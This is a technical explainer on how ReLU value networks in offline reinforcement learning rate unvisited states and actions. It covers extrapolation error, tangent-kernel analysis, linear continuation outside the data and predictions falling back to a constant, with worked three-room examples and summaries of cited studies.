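# How ReLU value networks extrapolate: feature co-adaptation, norm growth and false value at unvisited states

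## How does a value network come to rate states it has never seen?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to the next state s'. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. An action that brings no reward now may lead to large rewards later, so most methods estimate a Q-value, Q(s,a), which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. A discount factor gamma, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less.

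A table can hold all the Q-values when there are few states and actions. A walking robot or a video game has far too many, so a neural network, called the value network or critic, replaces the table. It outputs a Q-value for any state and action, including states that were never recorded. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) points out that a state-action pair missing from the data keeps its initial value forever in a table, whereas in a network all pairs share the same parameters, so training on some pairs changes the values of the rest. How the network arrives at those values matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded steps and cannot try anything out.

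### Three rooms

Suppose a robot moves through a building with three rooms. The rooms are the states, the doors are the actions, and gamma is 0.9. Room A has one door, which leads to room B. Room B has a front door, which leads out of the building and ends the episode, and four side doors, which lead to room C. Room C has one exit, which also ends the episode. The front door gives a reward of 10, and every other door gives 0. Under the best policy, the true Q-values are 10 for the front door, 0 for each side door and for the exit of C, and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the door in A.

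Temporal-difference (TD) learning finds such values one step at a time. For a recorded step from s to s', the TD target is

r + gamma × (the highest Q(s',a') over all actions a'),

or just r if the step ended the episode. Training moves Q(s,a) towards this target by shrinking the squared gap between the two, the TD error. The target contains the network's own estimate for the next state, and the name for this is bootstrapping.

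Suppose the dataset holds two steps, one from A to B and one from B out through the front door, and all estimates start at 0. The front door's target is 10 from the beginning. The target for the door in A is 0.9 × 0 = 0 at first, and it rises to 9 only once the front door's estimate has reached 10. Training has then carried the reward back one room, and it can carry an error back the same way.

A target that shifts with every training step makes learning unstable, so most algorithms compute it from a target network, a delayed copy of the value network with frozen parameters. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, describe refreshing the copy either by overwriting it after a fixed number of steps or by blending in a small share of the current parameters at every step (0.5% in their experiments). In the building, the door in A would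 keep its target of 0 until a refresh. The delay slows bootstrapping, but any set of values that satisfies all the targets without a target network also satisfies them with one.

### Features and two kinds of norm

The networks in question use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies the ReLU. The outputs of the last hidden layer are the features, written phi(s,a). One more set of weights, w, turns them into a value:

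Q(s,a) = w · phi(s,a).

*DR3* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) uses this split to study what TD learning does to the features. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. A state-action pair can therefore get a high value because its feature vector points along w or because that vector is long. If w = (1, 4), features of (1, 2) give the value 9, which is correct for the door in A. Features of (2, 4) point in the same direction but are twice as long, so they give 18.

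The feature norm is the length of phi(s,a), and it differs from input to input. The weight norm is the length of the vector of all the network's parameters, so the whole network has just one at any given moment. In the example, the two inputs have different feature norms under the same weights. Doubling the weights and constants of the last hidden layer and halving w would double every feature norm without changing any value. In research on runaway values, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) track the weight norm in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, while Kumar and colleagues track dot products between feature vectors, which depend on the feature norm. Growth in either norm is not by itself evidence of growth in the other.

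### Extrapolation error

The two recorded steps contain nothing about the side doors, yet the network rates them. Suppose its estimates for the four are −12, −5, 2 and 15. All four doors are worth 0, so the errors average zero. The TD target for the door in A, however, uses only the highest estimate in room B, which is now 15 for a side door when it should be 10 for the front door. The target becomes 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 instead of 9, and training raises the estimate for the door in A to 13.5. A robot that follows these values walks from A to B, takes the side door, and earns nothing.

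Fujimoto and colleagues named this extrapolation error. They say a value update goes wrong when the policy selects an unfamiliar action at the next state, so that the target depends on a state-action pair that is rare in the dataset or missing from it. They stress that the error need not be positive, but it becomes a persistent overestimate because the maximum selects whichever action has the largest overestimate. The side door at −12 does no harm to the target, but if it had been a good door, the robot would have missed it. They list missing data as the first cause and add two more. A finite sample gives an inaccurate estimate of how often a random environment produces each next state, and the training loss gives most weight to the pairs that are common in the dataset, which may not be the pairs that matter for the policy.

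"Extrapolation" strictly means prediction outside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains all the data points. The word is used more loosely here, because the error that Fujimoto and colleagues describe can also arise at an input between recorded ones.

In 2018 Fujimoto and colleagues tested the effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Hopper's actions are continuous, so a program can't compare them one by one. Instead a second network, the actor, learns to output the action with the highest Q-value. They used an algorithm of this type, called DDPG, to train offline agents, which learn only from experience that other agents gather. In the first test the data came from an agent that explored with a lot of random noise, and in the second it came from a trained expert. In the third, the offline agent learned alongside the agent that was gathering the data.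 The offline agent did much worse than the data-gathering agent in all three tests, and its value estimates became unstable or diverged. In the side-by-side test it fell behind in every trial, even though both agents ran the same algorithm on the same growing store of steps. On the expert's data it soon moved to actions that the expert had never taken.

The Hopper tests do not separate the three causes, but two other tests point to missing data. DDPG learned successfully from only 5,000 random steps on a swinging pendulum and a two-jointed arm, tasks small enough that random actions reach most of the reachable states.

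Recent work still accepts this diagnosis. *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats extrapolation error on unfamiliar actions as the field's central challenge, and Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains it by the same chain of maximization and bootstrapping. *SMAC* (2026) adds a second loop through the policy. An overestimate raises the target and also trains the policy to choose the overrated action more often.

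### Why the dataset never corrects it

An agent that could act in the building would soon correct the error. It would open the side door, get no reward there or on leaving room C, and the next updates would pull the estimate of 15 down towards 0. Fujimoto and colleagues remark that overestimates can even help in that setting, because they send the agent to places where it has little data. An offline agent collects no new state-action pairs that could correct the estimate, as *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes.

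The training loss doesn't reveal the problem either. With the front door at 10, the side door at 15 and the door in A at 13.5, both recorded steps match their targets exactly, so the TD error is zero. Longer training won't help, and a thousand more recordings won't either if whoever made them always used the front door.

Fujimoto and colleagues proved that tabular Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values of a different problem, in which every missing action ends the episode and pays its initial table value. If the side doors start at 20, the door in A ends at 18. Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that, in an environment without randomness, a dataset is guaranteed to give the exact value of a policy only if the policy keeps to recorded state-action pairs. For a robot that uses only the two recorded doors, the dataset gives the exact values, 10 and 9. A network also has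 no data on the missing pairs, but its values for them change during training.

### An unseen action, an unlikely action, an unvisited state

"Unseen" covers two cases, and collecting more data of the same kind fixes only one of them. Suppose a data collector opens a certain side door on one visit in a hundred. A dataset of twenty visits will then contain no example of that action about four times in five. When it is missing, the action is out-of-sample, meaning that the data lacks it at that state even though the collecting policy could have taken it. More data from the same collector would eventually include it. If instead the collector never uses side doors and only the learned policy does, the action is out-of-distribution, and no amount of data from that collector will contain it.

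Many authors use "out-of-sample" and "out-of-distribution" interchangeably. Kumar and colleagues distinguish them because they found, in 2021 on two Atari games, that targets built on out-of-sample actions change the course of training even when those actions come from the policy that collected the data. Keeping a policy close to the data therefore does not fully avoid the problem.

The robot can overrate an action even when it has data on it, if the action leads to an unvisited state. Suppose the dataset gains a third recorded step, from B through a side door into C, with reward 0. The side door is now in the data, but its target is 0.9 times the value of the exit of C, and no recorded step starts in C. If the network happens to rate that exit at 20, the side door gets 18 and the door in A gets 16.2.

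Recordings of whole episodes mostly avoid this, since each next state is also the starting point of the following step. The learned policy can still reach unvisited states when it is deployed, but those states are not used to compute the training targets. Recordings that stop early may not avoid the problem. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied methods that fit a model of the environment to the data, then use it to generate short synthetic runs from recorded states. Some states can appear only at the last step of such a run, whatever the policy. Their values are used in targets but never updated directly, which Sims and colleagues call "bootstrapping from the void."

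They tested this explanation by replacing the fitted model with the true environment. If model errors were the problem, performance should have improved, but the existing methods failed on most tasks. On a simulated two-legged walker, trained with a fitted model, the Q-values grew exponentially. Rewards of around 100 million would have been needed to explain them, but the rewards the agent sampled stayed below 10. In a small environment built for the purpose, correcting the estimates only at the edge-of-reach states was enough to fix the training. This is fairly direct evidence that unvisited states can ruin a value network even without model errors. Newer methods address both unfamiliar states and unfamiliar actions. For example, SCAS, described in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), steers the agent back from such states and suppresses such actions.

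### The tangent kernel

The 15 for the side door was an invented number. To say where such a number comes from in a real network, one has to follow a single training step. The step changes the parameters so as to raise, say, the front door's value, and because the side door's value depends on the same parameters, it moves too. Achiam and colleagues worked out by how much. To a first approximation, a training step on the pair x changes the value at another pair z by

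learning rate × k(z,x) × (target − current value at x).

The tangent kernel k(z,x) is the dot product of two gradients of the network's output with respect to all its parameters, one taken at x and the other at z. When the kernel value is large, training at one pair strongly changes the estimate at the other. Suppose the front door's kernel value with itself is 1 and its kernel value with the side door is 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, a front-door target of 10 and both estimates at 0, one step raises the front door's estimate by 1 and the side door's by 1.5, even though only the front door has data.

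In general the kernel itself changes as the parameters do. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), the paper that introduced it, proved that it stays constant throughout training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In that limit the final prediction at any input has a closed form. Let X stand for the training inputs and y for their targets. Write K(X,X) for the table of kernel values among the training inputs, and K(x,X) for the row of kernel values between a new input x and each of them. At every moment of training, the predictions at X change by K(X,X) times the errors that remain there, and the prediction at x changes by K(x,X) times the same errors. If the network starts with an output of zero and ends by fitting every target, the errors added up over the whole of training must equal K(X,X)^-1 y. The prediction at x is then

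f(x) = K(x,X) K(X,X)^-1 y.

Each prediction is a weighted sum of the training targets, and the kernel sets the weights. In the building, suppose each of the two recorded doors, the front door and the door in A, has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other. Suppose also that the gradient at a side door points the same way as the gradient at the front door but is 1.5 times as long. The side door then has a kernel value of 0.75 with the door in A and 1.5 with the front door. The formula gives the target in A a weight of 0 and the front door's target of 10 a weight of 1.5, so the predicted value at the side door is 15, which is higher than any reward in the building.

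The tangent kernel formula can produce values outside the range of its training targets, with no limit on the error, because its weights can be above 1 or below 0. Older kernel methods for reinforcement learning average the targets with positive weights that sum to 1, so their estimates stay within that range. This limits their errors but doesn't guarantee a good policy. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states in which such a method, trained on perfect behaviour, rates the same action higher in both states, although that action is rewarded in only one.

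Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* that a fully trained ReLU network comes arbitrarily close to the formula, with high probability, if its layers are wide enough and its initial output is small enough. The theorem applies to test inputs of length 1 and fixed targets. In image classification, they found that the infinitely wide networks were 5 to 6 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary ones, so the kernel doesn't capture everything ordinary networks do.

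In TD learning, the targets y contain the network's own predictions. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, extended the formula to this case for environments without randomness. While the target network is frozen, y is fixed, and the kernel stays constant even when the batches of training data change. Long training on one batch then changes the prediction at x by K(x,X) K(X,X)^-1 times the gap between the targets and the old predictions at X. The value at an unvisited pair accumulates these corrections and depends on the order of the batches. They checked on a small grid world that the training loss settles each time new data arrives. This check does not measure accuracy at unvisited pairs.

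Once the target network refreshes, the side door's value of 15 enters y through the door in A. In the example the effect stops there, because the side door puts no weight on A's target. With enough weight on it, the higher target would raise the side door's value, which would raise the target again, and this self-excitation can make the values diverge. Yue and colleagues analyzed this loop using the tangent kernel of ordinary finite-width networks. The kernel should drift in such networks, but in their 2023 experiments with three-layer networks its direction eventually settled, for reasons they could not explain. The formula is therefore a reasonable first guide to an ordinary value network, though not a proven one. Its predictions far from the data depend on the row K(x,X), which generally does not fade with distance for a ReLU network, because such a network continues almost linearly outside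 its data.

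## What shape does a ReLU network take outside its training data?

A single ReLU unit has one bend, at 0 for relu(x) and at 1 for relu(x − 1). A network with one input and one hidden layer adds up bent lines like these, so its graph is straight between bends and stays straight forever past the last one. With more inputs and more layers, the bends become boundaries that divide the input space into regions. Inside each region the network is still exactly linear, with a fixed slope and a constant term.

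### The slope formula

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write out the slope for a network of any depth. At a given input x, which here stands for the state and the action together, some hidden units are active and the rest output zero. Let M_l be the mask of hidden layer l, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every other. Multiplying by the mask then has the same effect as applying the ReLU. While the set of active units stays the same, the whole network is a chain of matrix multiplications with some constants added along the way, and it collapses to

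Q(x) = v · x + c, where v = w M_L W_L ... M_2 W_2 M_1 W_1.

Here W_l is the weight matrix of hidden layer l, w is the vector of output weights, and c is the combined constant term. Each entry of the slope v is the change in Q when the corresponding input coordinate rises by 1.

The slope changes only when some unit switches on or off. For a fixed pattern in the earlier layers, each unit switches at a flat boundary, so a region is the set of inputs on the correct side of one flat boundary per hidden unit. Such a region is convex, meaning it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N on-off patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Convolutional layers, skip connections and max pooling preserve these properties, so the formula also covers networks that take video game images as input.

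Hein and colleagues prove that every ray from the origin eventually stays in a single linear region, because the regions are convex and finite in number. If a ray left a region and later returned, the region would contain two points of the ray but not the whole segment between them, so it would not be convex. The ray can therefore pass through each region only once and must eventually stay in one. From there on, the output is a linear function of the distance travelled. The same argument works for a ray from any starting point.

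Hein and colleagues studied classifiers, which convert raw scores into probabilities. Far out along almost any ray, the class scores are linear with different slopes, so the gaps between them grow without limit and the probability of one class approaches 1. A value network uses its raw output as the Q-value, without converting it to a probability, so any growth along the ray enters the TD targets that use it.

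True values are bounded if the rewards are bounded. With rewards of at most 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, no policy can have a discounted return above 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. If the last linear piece of a network slopes upward along an endless ray, its estimate eventually exceeds 100 and is too high from there on. If the piece slopes downward, the estimate eventually becomes too low.

The ray argument doesn't determine how far out the last linear region begins or the network's slope in that region. For example, adding the unit relu(x − 1000) to a network leaves its output unchanged for every x below 1,000 and adds a bend at x = 1,000.

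### Three networks that agree on the data

Suppose x is a single number and all the data lie between 0 and 1. Consider a rising network, relu(x) + relu(x − 1), and a falling network, relu(x) − 2 relu(x − 1). Between 0 and 1 the unit relu(x − 1) is off, so both networks output exactly x. Past 1 both units are on, and the slope formula gives 1 + 1 = 2 for the rising network and 1 − 2 = −1 for the falling one. At x = 10 the rising network outputs 10 + 9 = 19 and the falling one outputs 10 − 18 = −8. More data between 0 and 1 would not help choose between them, since both fit it perfectly.

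The two networks differ only in their output weights, which are (1, 1) in the rising network and (1, −2) in the falling one. At x = 10, both have the feature vector (10, 9), whose norm is about 13.5, compared with 1 at the edge of the data. A long feature vector far from the data therefore makes a value of large magnitude possible, but the output weights determine whether that value is high or low.

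With output weights of (1, −1), the same features give a network that outputs a constant 1 past the data. Hong and Kratsios (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning*, prove that for any one-dimensional dataset, some ReLU network passes through all the points, runs straight between neighbours, and stays constant on both sides of the data. They also prove that in higher dimensions, if the target changes by at most L per unit of distance, some ReLU network fits it closely on a cube, with an error outside of at most L times the distance from the cube, plus a small constant. These existence proofs show that the architecture allows modest extrapolation, but they do not show that training would find such a network.

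Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, warn against confusing the question of which functions an architecture can represent with the question of which of those functions gradient descent finds. The picture of flat-sided regions answers the first question, but the second requires a theory of training such as the tangent kernel. The architecture of a ReLU network guarantees a straight continuation under any training method, including TD learning, but does not determine its slope.

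In the small example, training would not determine the slope outside the data. The unit relu(x − 1) outputs zero on all the data, so its gradient there is zero and its output weight keeps its initial value. A wide network has many units that bend in different places, and most are active on at least some of the data, so the training targets influence how the network extrapolates.

### The slope that gradient descent finds

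Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, worked out what happens in the infinitely wide limit, where the tangent kernel stays constant. Their Theorem 1 concerns a network with one hidden layer, trained on fixed targets with squared loss and very small steps. Take any direction v, go out to the point t·v, and measure the average slope over a further stretch of length h:

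(f(t·v + h·v) − f(t·v)) / h.

As t grows, this approaches a constant β_v, which depends on the direction and the training data. The bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

The proof rewrites the trained network as a regression on an infinite list of kernel features. Unlike phi(s,a), these features come from the network's gradients and stay fixed during training. The proof appends a coordinate equal to 1 to the input x to represent the added constant. Each random direction u then contributes the features x and u·x when u·x is at least 0, and zeros otherwise. Training finds the coefficients with the smallest Euclidean norm among all those that fit the targets exactly.

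With every switch fixed, all these features are linear in x, so only changes in the switches can bend the prediction. The input at distance t is (t·v, 1), and its direction approaches (v, 0) as t grows. When v has length 1, the angle between these two directions is arctan(1/t). A switch can differ from its final setting only if its boundary passes through the wedge between them, which is true of about 3% of the switches at t = 10 and 0.3% at t = 100. The share of switches that flip during a stretch of length h falls roughly as h/t². The features they multiply grow with t, so their effect on the slope also fades as 1/t.

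The closed form for the tangent kernel, f(x) = K(x,X) K(X,X)^-1 y, then gives the slope explicitly. Far out, each kernel value in the row K(x,X) grows at a steady rate along the ray. If k_v is the row of these rates, then

β_v = k_v K(X,X)^-1 y.

Multiplying every target by a constant therefore multiplies the slope in every direction by the same constant. With bootstrapping, inflated estimates at the recorded pairs should also make the continuation steeper. This claim about bootstrapping is an inference from the formula, since Xu and colleagues trained only on fixed targets.

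### Measured fits

The theorem assumes infinite width and gives a rate, but not the size of the error near the data. In 2020 Xu and colleagues therefore tested ordinary networks, with two or four layers of 64 to 512 units, on more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings. For each trained network they drew 5,000 random directions, recorded the predictions at 100 points from the edge of the data outwards, and fitted a straight line to them. R-squared, which is 1 for a perfectly straight line, was above 0.99 in more than 96% of the fits.

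That is strong evidence that the predictions become straight, but weaker evidence that they do so right at the edge of the training data. The points reached out to about ten times the range of the training data, and a line whose slope doubled after the first tenth of that distance would still score above 0.999. This measure could therefore easily miss a bend within one data range of the edge, where most unfamiliar actions would lie. However, Xu and colleagues' plots do look straight almost from the edge.

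Later fits agree with those plots. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on a sine, a straight line and a parabola, with five random starts each. Outside the data, the networks continued the local trend from the edge. This result adds to the theorem, which does not establish that the final slope equals the slope at the edge of the data.

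Extrapolating in a straight line is correct only if the target is also straight. Xu and colleagues found large errors for three kinds of target that curve along rays from the origin: quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. They trained on inputs with coordinates up to 0.5 or 1 and tested on coordinates up to 2, 5 or 10. None of the settings they tried eliminated these large errors.

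Rocha and colleagues fitted x² on the range from −3 to 3. At x = 3 the parabola has height 9 and slope 6, so a ReLU network that keeps this slope roughly follows the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 the line gives 27 instead of 36, and its error at any x beyond 3 is (x − 3)², the square of the distance past the edge. The network's predictions are too low because a parabola that opens upward stays above its tangent. For a target that levels off, such as the square root, the tangent lies above the curve and the predictions are too high.

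Rocha and colleagues trained networks with 12 hidden units on 5, 10, 25 and 150 points of the same parabola. With more data, the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12, while the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The extra data mostly moved the bends to better places. Outside the range there are no points to determine where a bend should go, so the last piece continues in a straight line.

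### When the straight line is correct

A ReLU network can predict a linear target correctly at any distance, provided the data cover enough directions. Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues covers targets of the form b · x and training distributions that include a connected region meeting every ray from the origin, such as a cube or sphere centred there. As the number of samples grows, an infinitely wide network's predictions converge to the target everywhere.

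The requirement is stricter than for ordinary linear regression, which needs only d independent examples in d dimensions. A ReLU network can have different slopes on opposite sides of the origin, because different units are active there. Xu and colleagues show that 2d examples suffice if they are d perpendicular vectors and their negatives. In two dimensions, four such points are enough to recover the exact function over the whole plane. To check this, they ran the kernel formula on 100 randomly rotated sets of such points, and the test error was zero up to rounding.

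The ordinary networks in their 2020 experiments behaved as Theorem 2 would suggest. Errors on linear targets were small when the training data covered all directions, but much larger when one coordinate was always 0.1 in training, or when some coordinates were always positive or always negative. Recorded behaviour often has gaps of this kind. If a driver never brakes in the recordings, the acceleration coordinate is never negative, so there is no data to determine the slope in the braking direction. Applying these results to value networks is an inference, since the experiments used ordinary regression.

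A ReLU network can also extrapolate correctly when the target has a few bends. Rocha and colleagues set two conditions for this. The architecture must be able to represent the target, and the data must distinguish the target from the other functions the architecture can represent. For a piecewise linear target, the second condition requires every bend to lie inside the training range. Their ReLU network recovered the absolute value |x|, whose only bend is at 0. But data on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth leave the other forty-seven undetermined.

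Even these conditions do not guarantee success. Xu and colleagues also trained networks on |x| and on sums of absolute values in several dimensions. With the same target and data range, only some training settings gave the correct continuation. For targets with bends, the outcome can therefore depend on choices such as the learning rate and the width, which the infinite-width theory leaves out.

### Growth without limit

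The slope β_v could in principle be zero in every direction, which would keep the predictions within limits. Ziomek and colleagues prove that this does not hold in general. Their Theorem 3.1 covers infinitely wide, fully connected networks of any depth, with ReLU or a similar activation and no normalization. For such a network there is a finite training set after which the expected output has no upper limit in size:

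sup over all x of |E[f(x)]| = infinity,

where the expectation E averages over the random initial weights.

The proof uses the growth of the kernel. For a ReLU network, K(x,x') grows in proportion to the length of x once x is long, and the growth is strictly upward if x and x' are less than 90° apart. The trained prediction is a weighted sum of kernel values, one per training input. Ziomek and colleagues choose training inputs that are all less than 90° apart and give them targets that are not all zero. The growing terms then cannot cancel in every direction, so the prediction grows without bound in at least one direction. They also plotted the kernel of finite networks before training, for inputs between −25 and 25, and its values rose steadily with the size of the inputs. In the infinitely wide case, a single layer normalization anywhere in the network removes this growth.

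Xu and colleagues had already found the straight-line behaviour for networks with one hidden layer. The newer theorem extends the growth result to any depth, but it only establishes that some dataset produces the growth. Vectors whose coordinates are all positive always have positive cosines with each other, so data from a robot whose sensors give only positive readings automatically meets the theorem's condition. If the readings are centred around zero and there are very many of them, most pairs of vectors are nearly perpendicular, and Ziomek and colleagues note that a dataset then rarely meets the condition. The output can still grow without limit when the condition fails, because the condition is sufficient for growth but not necessary. A linear target on well-spread data also makes the output grow forever, and in that case the growth is correct.

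### Rays, ranges and other activations

Theorem 1 concerns rays from the origin. If a robot's state is fixed and its action grows stronger, the input moves along a line that generally misses the origin. The ray argument of Hein and colleagues also covers this line, but gives no rate. The proof of Xu and colleagues should carry over, because far out the line points in nearly the same direction as a ray from the origin, though they do not state this case. Neither result covers gaps inside the data. An unrecorded action between two recorded ones lies within the convex hull, where the network may still bend.

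Real inputs can't grow without limit, because a motor has a maximum force and a pixel a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. But when they scaled up images of random noise in 2018 and clipped the pixels to the valid range, ordinary classifiers were still more than 95% confident about some of the resulting images. More recently, Rocha and colleagues fitted networks to a parabola and found that the predictions diverged from the true curve immediately outside the range of the training data.

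Linear extrapolation can cause a serious error even when actions are limited to a fixed range. Suppose a robot can push with a force u between 0 and 2, and the true value of pushing is 8u − 4u². The best force is 1, with a value of 4, and the maximum force has a value of 0. If the data stop at u = 0.5, the value there is 3 and the slope is 4. A network that continues this line predicts a value of 3 + 4 × 1.5 = 9 for the maximum force. An actor trained to find the highest Q-value would therefore choose the maximum force, even though its true value is 0.

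Other activations give other shapes. A sigmoid network levels off on both sides, as the sigmoid itself does, but not necessarily at a sensible value. In the parabola test of Rocha and colleagues, the sigmoid network flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, while the true value at the edge of the data was 9. Xu and colleagues found that networks with the similar tanh activation extrapolated well when the target was also a tanh and the training range was wide, but not on the other targets they tested. Two-layer networks with a squaring activation could extrapolate a quadratic function, but four-layer ones failed because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

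A network using GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, can grow on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows on one side and goes to zero on the other. Rocha and colleagues found this when they trained a GELU network with 64 hidden units on the parabola. The 34 units with positive input weights grew to the right, and the 30 with negative input weights grew to the left. The network's final slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 it gave about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000. In a wider test, 14 of 15 GELU networks grew on both sides. The exception had only positive input weights, and it returned to a constant on the left.

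Rocha and colleagues limit the claim of endless growth to regression networks with an unbounded output and no normalization. A plain ReLU critic matches that description, although all of these fits used fixed targets and few inputs. The outputs of trained networks with many inputs have also drifted towards a constant as the networks were evaluated far from their data.

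## When do predictions fall back to a constant instead?

Growth along a straight line is not the only thing that can happen far from the data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on images and text and found that predictions on unfamiliar inputs usually drifted towards one fixed value. That value was close to the optimal constant solution, which is the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For N training examples with labels y_i and a loss function L, it is the constant c that minimizes

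(1/N) × the sum of L(c, y_i) over all i.

Under squared error, the best constant c is the average label. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the share of each class in the training data. The third loss, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, trains a network to output a mean and a spread. Its best constant is the average label and the spread of all the labels, which is usually wide.

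### Eight datasets and three losses

Seven of the eight datasets contained images, including pictures of everyday objects, faces and skin lesions, and the eighth contained Amazon reviews. Kang and colleagues trained each network on one kind of input and tested it on another. For example, they trained on photographs and tested on sketches, or trained on sharp images of faces and tested on blurred ones.

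To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a second, simpler classifier to tell it apart from the training set. Their score is the average probability this classifier gives that a test example came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. They also measured the average distance between the main network's predictions and the optimal constant. This distance generally fell as the score rose under all three losses.

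Outputs that merely shrink towards zero would not explain this. With the Gaussian loss, the predicted spread grew as the images became less familiar.

Two details of the design weaken the evidence a little. First, a high score doesn't always mean a hard test set, since a set of only one familiar type of image would also be easy to tell apart from the full training set. Second, Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted Amazon reviews that had been misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may itself have brought the predictions closer to the constant.

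Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Adversarial images, which a search procedure alters to mislead the network, moved a digit classifier's predictions away from the constant. Adding impulse noise to images of faces did the same to a network that estimated age, although blurring those images moved its predictions toward the constant, as expected. The noise raised the predicted ages, and they suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

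### How the features shrink

The proposed explanation is that, after training, each weight matrix strongly amplifies only a few directions, and the features of familiar inputs lie mostly along them. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside these directions, so multiplying them by the matrix gives a shorter vector. The next layer shortens it again. If each of four layers passes on half the usual length, one sixteenth remains at the end. The biases, the constants added at each layer, do not depend on the input, so they come to dominate the output.

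Kang and colleagues measured these steps on rotated digits and noisy photographs. As the inputs became less familiar, the product of weights and features in the later layers had a smaller norm, and a smaller share of each feature vector lay along the weight matrix's main directions. They also calculated the network's output with the input to a late layer set to zero, and it was close to the optimal constant. The trends were similar in a larger image network and in small networks with batch normalization, layer normalization or no normalization.

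Later evidence on feature norms is mixed. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that the features of unfamiliar inputs cluster near the origin even after ordinary cross-entropy training. But Müller and Hein (2025) argue in *Mahalanobis++* that smaller norms on unfamiliar inputs are not a general rule, and that the evidence for them comes mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. They found that norms varied widely even among familiar images in one modern image model. A standard detector of unfamiliar images improved on 41 of 44 models when they discarded the norm and kept only the direction. Direction therefore seems to be a more reliable sign of unfamiliarity than norm, at least for that detector.

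### Scaling an input up or replacing it

The same network can grow without limit along one line and return a constant elsewhere. Suppose the inputs have two coordinates, x1 and x2, and the data consist of (1, 0) with target 8 and (−1, 0) with target 2. The network

Q(x) = 5 + 3 relu(x1) − 3 relu(−x1)

fits both points, and 5 is the mean target. Scaling the first point up to (10, 0) raises the output to 35. Replacing it with (0, 1), which is just as long but points in a new direction, makes both features zero and gives 5. Most unfamiliar inputs would fall between these cases. The input (0.1, 0.995) gives 5.3, close to the constant, but scaling it up a hundredfold gives 35 again. The linear growth that Xu and colleagues proved therefore does not conflict with a constant at unfamiliar inputs of ordinary size.

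The example assumes that the weights on x2 are zero. Without weight decay, training on these two points would leave those weights at their initial values, because x2 is always zero in the data. They are therefore negligible only if they start small or if training includes weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero.

Kang and colleagues' theorem allows predictions either to fall back to a constant or to grow without limit. It covers deep ReLU networks without biases, trained as classifiers on inputs of length at most 1. When these networks are sufficiently deep and wide, each weight matrix responds almost entirely to a single direction. If an input's features have little component along that direction at any layer, the output is small. But doubling the input also doubles the output, so the output grows without limit along any ray from the origin where it is not zero.

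The number of input coordinates matters because a random direction in a large space barely overlaps with any small set of directions. Suppose the first layer responds to only 10 directions. Those directions contain on average 10/784, or about 1.3%, of the squared length of a random 28 by 28 pixel image. For a robot's state vector of 11 numbers, the share is 10/11, or about 91%. The difference is smaller for real images because they share edges and textures. A joint's speed may also go well beyond its recorded range, whereas pixel brightness is capped.

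Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two findings similarly. They suggest that, besides high-dimensional inputs, normalization that limits the features and outputs that are probabilities may also cause constant predictions. But Kang and colleagues saw predictions drift toward a constant under squared error, where outputs are unbounded, and saw features shrink without normalization. Neither probability outputs nor normalization seems necessary, so high-dimensional input is the likelier cause.

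### The constant for a value network

Kang and colleagues left Q-learning for future work, so applying their result to a value network is an inference. The labels there are the TD targets, and the constant that minimizes squared error is their mean.

If the network predicts the mean target of 5 at unvisited states, it overestimates a dead end with a true value of 0 by 5 and underestimates a state worth 12 by 7. Bootstrapping carries both errors into the targets for preceding steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, an unrewarded step into the dead end gets a target of 4.5 instead of 0, and an unrewarded step into the better state gets 4.5 instead of 10.8.

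The mean target depends on the network's estimates. If the average estimate at the next states equals the mean target c, then c = average reward + 0.9c. An average reward of 0.5 per step gives c = 5. If the estimates at all the next states rise by 1, the mean target rises by 0.9, and the fallback value for every unfamiliar state rises with it.

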